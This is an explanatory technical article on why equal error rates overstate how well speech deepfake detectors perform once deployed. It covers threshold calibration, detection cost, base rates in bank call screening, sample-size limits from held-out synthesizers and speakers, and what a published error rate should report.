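A bank that screens calls must set its detector's threshold before the calls arrive, and it may never learn which callers were synthetic. A tester who calculates an EER already knows which recordings are synthetic and uses that knowledge to choose the threshold.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, measured what happens without that advantage. They took a public detector that combines XLS-R with AASIST and was trained on ASVspoof 2019. They set its threshold at the EER point on ASVspoof 2019 evaluation clips, then used the same threshold on two other collections:

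| Test data | EER | Real clips rejected at the 2019 threshold | Synthetic clips accepted at the 2019 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.21% | about 0.2% | about 0.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 11.18% | 78.7% | 0.3% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 7.92% | 33.9% | 0.2% |

The detector's EER of 11.18% on In-the-Wild means it would get about one clip in nine wrong at the threshold where its two error rates are equal. At its own threshold, it rejected nearly four out of five real recordings and missed almost no fakes. It still ranked most of the clips correctly, but the real ones scored much lower than the real speech in ASVspoof 2019.

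Training data can also affect whether a detector's errors fall on real speech or on fakes. In *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026), two detectors of the same design, trained on different data, had almost identical EERs, but at thresholds of −1.38 and 1.45. With a fixed cutoff at 50% probability, the version trained on varied synthesizers made its errors on real speech, while the version trained on varied real speech made them on fakes. In *AUDDT*, Zhu and colleagues use accuracy at a single threshold as their main measure because a deployed detector needs one threshold for all conditions.

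### Detection cost and calibration

The minimum detection cost used to rank ASVspoof 5 entries gives the two kinds of error different weights, but it still takes the best threshold for the test's own labels. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the actual detection cost, which applies the same formula at a threshold fixed in advance:

threshold = −log β, where β = (cost of rejecting a real clip ÷ cost of accepting a synthetic one) × (share of real clips ÷ share of synthetic clips)

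In ASVspoof 5, β is the weight of 1.90 in the cost formula, so the threshold is −0.64.

That threshold works only if the score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is if the clip is real than if it is synthetic. A score of zero means the evidence is equally probable in both cases. The organizers assumed that 5% of clips are synthetic, so the initial odds that a clip is real are 19 to 1. Accepting a fake is treated as ten times as bad as rejecting a real clip, so accepting is the better choice when the final odds that the clip is real are above 10 to 1. The final odds are the initial odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so that ratio must be above 10/19, or about 0.53, whose natural logarithm is −0.64.

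A detector is calibrated if its scores can be taken at face value in this way. The challenge summary by Wang and colleagues shows how little calibration has to do with separating the two classes:

| Open-condition entry | EER | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| T27 | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 |

T45 separated real from synthetic speech better than any other entry. But its scores all lay between 0 and 1, above the threshold of −0.64, so it accepted every clip as real, and its actual cost was the same as that of having no detector. T27's team had calibrated their system's scores with logistic regression, and the system's actual cost was only slightly above its minimum cost.

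T45 was not unusual, since 14 of the 34 open entries had an actual cost of exactly 1.000. The organizers encouraged but did not require calibrated scores, and calibration could not improve a team's rank.

Wang and colleagues greatly reduced T45's cost across a wide range of thresholds by treating each score y as a probability and replacing it with log(y/(1 − y)). The threshold of −0.64 then corresponds to an original score of about 0.345, which is in the middle of T45's range instead of below it. The EER and the minimum cost didn't change, because the clips stayed in the same order.

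### Whether the repair holds for a new synthesizer

Turning a score into a likelihood ratio requires knowing how often real and synthetic clips receive that score. Suppose 2% of real clips and 20% of clips from the known synthesizers receive a certain score. The likelihood ratio is then ten to one in favor of the clip being synthetic. If only 2% of clips from a new synthesizer receive that score, it doesn't help distinguish them from real clips, but a detector calibrated on the known synthesizers will still output a ratio of ten to one.

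The ASVspoof 5 result is somewhat encouraging on this point, because the official training data contained none of the 16 evaluation attacks and T27's team calibrated its detector without the evaluation labels. However, the actual cost combines all 16 attacks, so it could be low even if the detector is badly calibrated for a few of them. Also, the real speech in every part of the dataset came from volunteers' audiobooks, which makes calibration easier to transfer.

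*From Scores to Evidence* describes a more direct test. The researchers fitted a calibrator on seven of the eight synthesizers in the ASVspoof 5 development data, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this until each synthesizer had been held out once. The average gap between the predicted probability that a clip was real and the actual share of real clips was 0.07, compared with 0.26 for a fixed rule. The remaining errors were systematic, and in the worst range, clips given an average 44% probability of being real were real 83% of the time.

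Results also differed by synthesizer. Compared with a simpler calibrator, the full one lowered the EER on A12 by 6.57 percentage points but slightly raised it on A14, so an average over eight synthesizers only weakly indicates how a detector will perform on one outside that set.

In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) built five small detectors, each for one known flaw in synthetic speech. They tried four sets of data for calibrating the detectors before combining them. They measured the result with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, on which a detector that always outputs "no evidence either way" scores 1. On ASVspoof 2019, only one calibration set brought the cost below 1. That set pooled clips from three synthesizers in the ASVspoof 2019 training data, one of which uses the same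 algorithm as an attack in the evaluation data.

Calibrating on fakes from ASVspoof 2015 failed. Calibrating each detector on a single ASVspoof 2019 synthesizer, chosen to match that detector's flaw, also failed, so using the right collection was not enough. With the successful set, calibration worked about as well when Negroni and colleagues used ten clips per synthesizer as when they used 1,000.

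This kind of repair can't fix some failures. Zhou and Wang prove that a transformation which keeps the scores in order can't change the EER, because every threshold on the new scores accepts the same clips as some threshold on the old ones. If a synthesizer's clips score higher than real speech, as A12's did, they will still score higher after the transformation.

Zhou and Wang also tested seven corrections that need no labels from the new data. One treats the top quarter of scores as real and the bottom quarter as synthetic, then recalibrates on those guesses. On In-the-Wild, it lowered the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4%. On the ASVspoof 2021 data, where 96% of the clips were synthetic, even the top quarter was mostly synthetic, and the corrected detector accepted every clip. Calls to a bank would have the opposite problem, because nearly all callers in the bottom quarter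 would be real customers.

### One synthetic call in a thousand

Even a well-placed threshold can produce mostly false alarms when synthetic speech is rare. Suppose that one call in 1,000 is synthetic and that a detector makes both kinds of error at the same rate, e. If p is the share of synthetic calls, the share of alarms that are right is:

p(1 − e) ÷ [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e]

For e, take the 0.27% and 11.86% that the wav2vec 2.0 detector scored on EchoFake's closed-set and open-set tests. In a million calls, the results would be:

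| | 0.27% error | 11.86% error |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic calls flagged, out of 1,000 | 997 | 881 |
| Real calls flagged, out of 999,000 | 2,697 | 118,481 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 27% | 0.7% |

The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, and the true rate will differ between a bank's telephone line and a fact-checker's inbox. The calculation assumes that the calls resemble the test clips and that the threshold produces equal error rates on them, which Zhou and Wang's results make doubtful. EchoFake's error rates count replayed human speech as spoofed, so they only illustrate the calculation here.

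Whether 27% is good enough depends on what the bank does after an alarm. If it calls the customer back on their registered number, about one call-back in four uncovers a synthetic caller. If it blocks the account, it locks out nearly three real customers for each synthetic caller it stops.

A bank wouldn't normally set its threshold for equal error rates when fakes are this rare. With the ASVspoof 5 costs, β rises from 1.90 to 99.9 when the share of synthetic clips falls from 5% to 0.1%. The bank should then reject a call only when the evidence favors "synthetic" by about 100 to 1. If the detector's scores are calibrated, the bank can recalculate the threshold without retraining the detector.

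The false alarm rate has to be about 0.09% for half the alarms to be right when the detector catches 90% of synthetic calls. Even verifying a rate this low is hard. EchoFake's closed-set test has 1,500 plain real clips, and a detector with this rate would raise one or two false alarms on them. A detector that raised none could still have a false alarm rate of 0.2%, even if every clip counted as an independent trial.

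In a criminal case, the starting odds depend on the other evidence, so a forensic expert reports a likelihood ratio and leaves those odds to the court. But the usual ratio in voice comparison measures support for two recordings having the same speaker, and a good clone can also receive a high ratio. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026), a practicing Czech examiner assessed recordings that included four voices cloned with ElevenLabs. Two of the four fully synthetic ElevenLabs recordings received ratios of 32.7 and 14.9 in favor of the same speaker, within the range of 3.1 to 388 for genuine recordings. The examiner did not flag either as synthetic, despite knowing that some recordings were.

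A detector could supply the missing evidence about origin. Malinka and colleagues would include its score in an expert opinion only after validation and calibration under conditions like those of the case. Otherwise, they think the examiner should call the recording's origin inconclusive.

### Counting synthesizers and speakers instead of clips

Thousands of clips from one synthesizer give a precise error rate for that synthesizer, but they are only one example of an unseen synthesizer. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026), a multilingual test of detection after audio processing, has 52,726 synthetic clips from ten TTS systems, so the sample size for predicting performance on an eleventh system is ten.

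Suppose a tester defines failure as missing more than 10% of a synthesizer's clips at a fixed threshold, and a detector passes on all five held-out systems. If it would fail on 45% of the synthesizers in use, the chance of drawing five that it passes is 0.55 to the fifth power, or about 5%. The test therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. For n systems and no failures, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

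| Held-out synthesizers, all passed | Upper limit on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

One failure among five would raise the limit to about 66%.

An average error rate across generators is also less certain than the number of clips suggests. Liu and Liu held out seven generators one at a time, and their detector's mean EER was 2.9%. Treating their 43,117 synthetic clips as independent gives a margin of error of less than 0.2 percentage points, but treating the seven generators as the sample gives a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5.3%. Even that interval is rough because seven is a small sample.

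All these limits assume that the tester drew the synthesizers at random from those in use. But researchers choose systems they can download or afford, and often include several versions of the same one. Criminals may prefer other tools, and a sample taken today can't include next year's. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the table suggests, and statistical methods alone can't determine how much larger.

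The analysis also needs to account for repeated clips from the same speaker. Malinka and colleagues warn that counting repeated judgments of the same speakers as independent would inflate their sample size. Suppose a test has 1,000 real clips, 50 from each of 20 people, and errors on clips from the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The standard correction divides 1,000 by 1 + 49 × 0.2, which leaves the equivalent of about 93 independent clips.

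A 1% false alarm rate could mean that the detector rejects one in 100 of every customer's calls, or that it rejects every call from one customer in 100. If a tester tries 50 new people and the detector habitually rejects none of them, it could still habitually reject up to 5.8% of customers, again assuming a random sample.

Testers can include this uncertainty by resampling whole speakers. They draw speakers at random with replacement, keep all of each speaker's clips, recalculate the error rate, and repeat this thousands of times. *From Scores to Evidence* reports intervals calculated this way from its 705 speakers, and for some comparisons it also resamples the eight held-out synthesizers.

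### Whether training data can cover real conditions

Berisha and colleagues argue that detectors will always meet conditions they haven't trained on. They list eight things that vary in use: recording devices, surroundings, codecs, platform processing, speaking styles, languages, accents and synthesis tools. If a detector needs n examples of each combination, the total is n times the product of the numbers of options in the eight categories. With five options in each, there are 390,625 combinations, and a sixth synthesis tool adds another 78,125. They call the growing shortfall "coverage debt", and conclude that security depends on the worst case rather than the average one because an attacker can look for the gaps.

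Kwok and colleagues tested three detectors. In the cross-testing results for the strongest one, error on synthesizers from 2024 rose most steeply when the real speech came from meetings, interviews or social media. Read speech remained the easiest for the detector.

Berisha and colleagues used the same trained detector throughout, so these results don't show that more training data would fail to keep up. They also averaged over synthesizers, although their argument is about the worst ones. The multiplication assumes that a detector learns nothing about one combination from another. They defend this assumption by saying that the differences between real and synthetic speech are too inconsistent to transfer.

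Broader training has nevertheless lowered errors on many unfamiliar collections. *VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) trained a detector on eight detection datasets and some partly synthetic speech. The detector had an EER of 0.24% on XMAD-Bench, a seven-language collection absent from its training data, though that data may have included some of the same synthesizers. Its EER was higher on other unfamiliar collections, at 5.19% on SONAR and 14.05% on one of the ADD 2022 tests.

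A larger version, trained on twelve more datasets, lowered the average EER over 14 test sets from 4.28% to 1.79%. The largest gains came where the new training data included material from the same collection as the test set or a related one. On Codecfake, for example, the EER fell from 4.97% to 0.12%. The EER rose slightly on In-the-Wild and ASVspoof 5. Detectors can evidently learn things that carry over to new combinations, but part of the improvement in such averages comes from training on data more like the test data.

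The larger version's errors on real speech also support the concern about worst cases. Xiao and Dang pooled 16 collections and set one threshold for all of them, which gave an EER of 4.04%. At that threshold, the detector flagged 92.9% of the real Russian audiobook clips in XMAD-Bench as fake, along with 32.2% of the Spanish and 15.4% of the Arabic real clips. With a separate threshold for each language, the EER was never above 1.95%. The smaller version flagged at most 3.1% of the real clips in any language.

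Xiao and Dang recommend choosing the threshold using real speech from the new language or setting. This is practical for a bank, which has plenty of genuine calls and needs no fakes to measure false alarms. The bank would still need fakes to measure how many the detector misses at the new threshold.

Another reply to the coverage argument is to watch for new conditions and retrain. Wang, Ge and Yamagishi (2025), in *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection*, found that they could detect new TTS systems by measuring how much a batch of clips differed from a reference set. Fine-tuning the detector on speech from those systems lowered its error.

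In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026) built a similar monitor that checks individual recordings and sends unfamiliar ones for review. Real recordings also drifted from the reference and raised alerts, so an alert may mean a new microphone rather than a new synthesizer. The defender can respond only after the new speech has started to arrive.

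The worst case matters more if an attacker can find it. An attacker with a copy of the detector can try many synthesizers and keep one that evades it, while someone calling a bank gets far less feedback and may not control the telephone codec. Berisha and colleagues recommend using detectors to flag suspicious recordings for further checks rather than as the main safeguard for high-stakes decisions.

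### What a published error rate needs beside it

To interpret an error rate, a reader needs these details:

- The held-out synthesizers and any close relatives in the training data, and the number of held-out speakers who supplied real clips, cloned voices or both.
- All the training data, including what went into a pretrained model. The same synthesizer can appear in several collections, and Xiao and Dang had to remove four systems in SpeechFake from their training data because they were also among the held-out generators in another collection.
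- The source of the real speech in training and in the test.
- The processing of each class, including sampling rate, compression, loudness and silence. Kim and colleagues suspect that their 11.25% false alarm rate in the ImageCLEF competition came from a rule of their own that labeled files not stored at 16 kHz as fake.
- The data used to set the threshold, and both error rates at that threshold. Zhou and Wang recommend giving these alongside the EER, and testing any label-free correction with at least two different mixes of real and synthetic clips.
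- A separate result for each synthesizer, with its number of clips.
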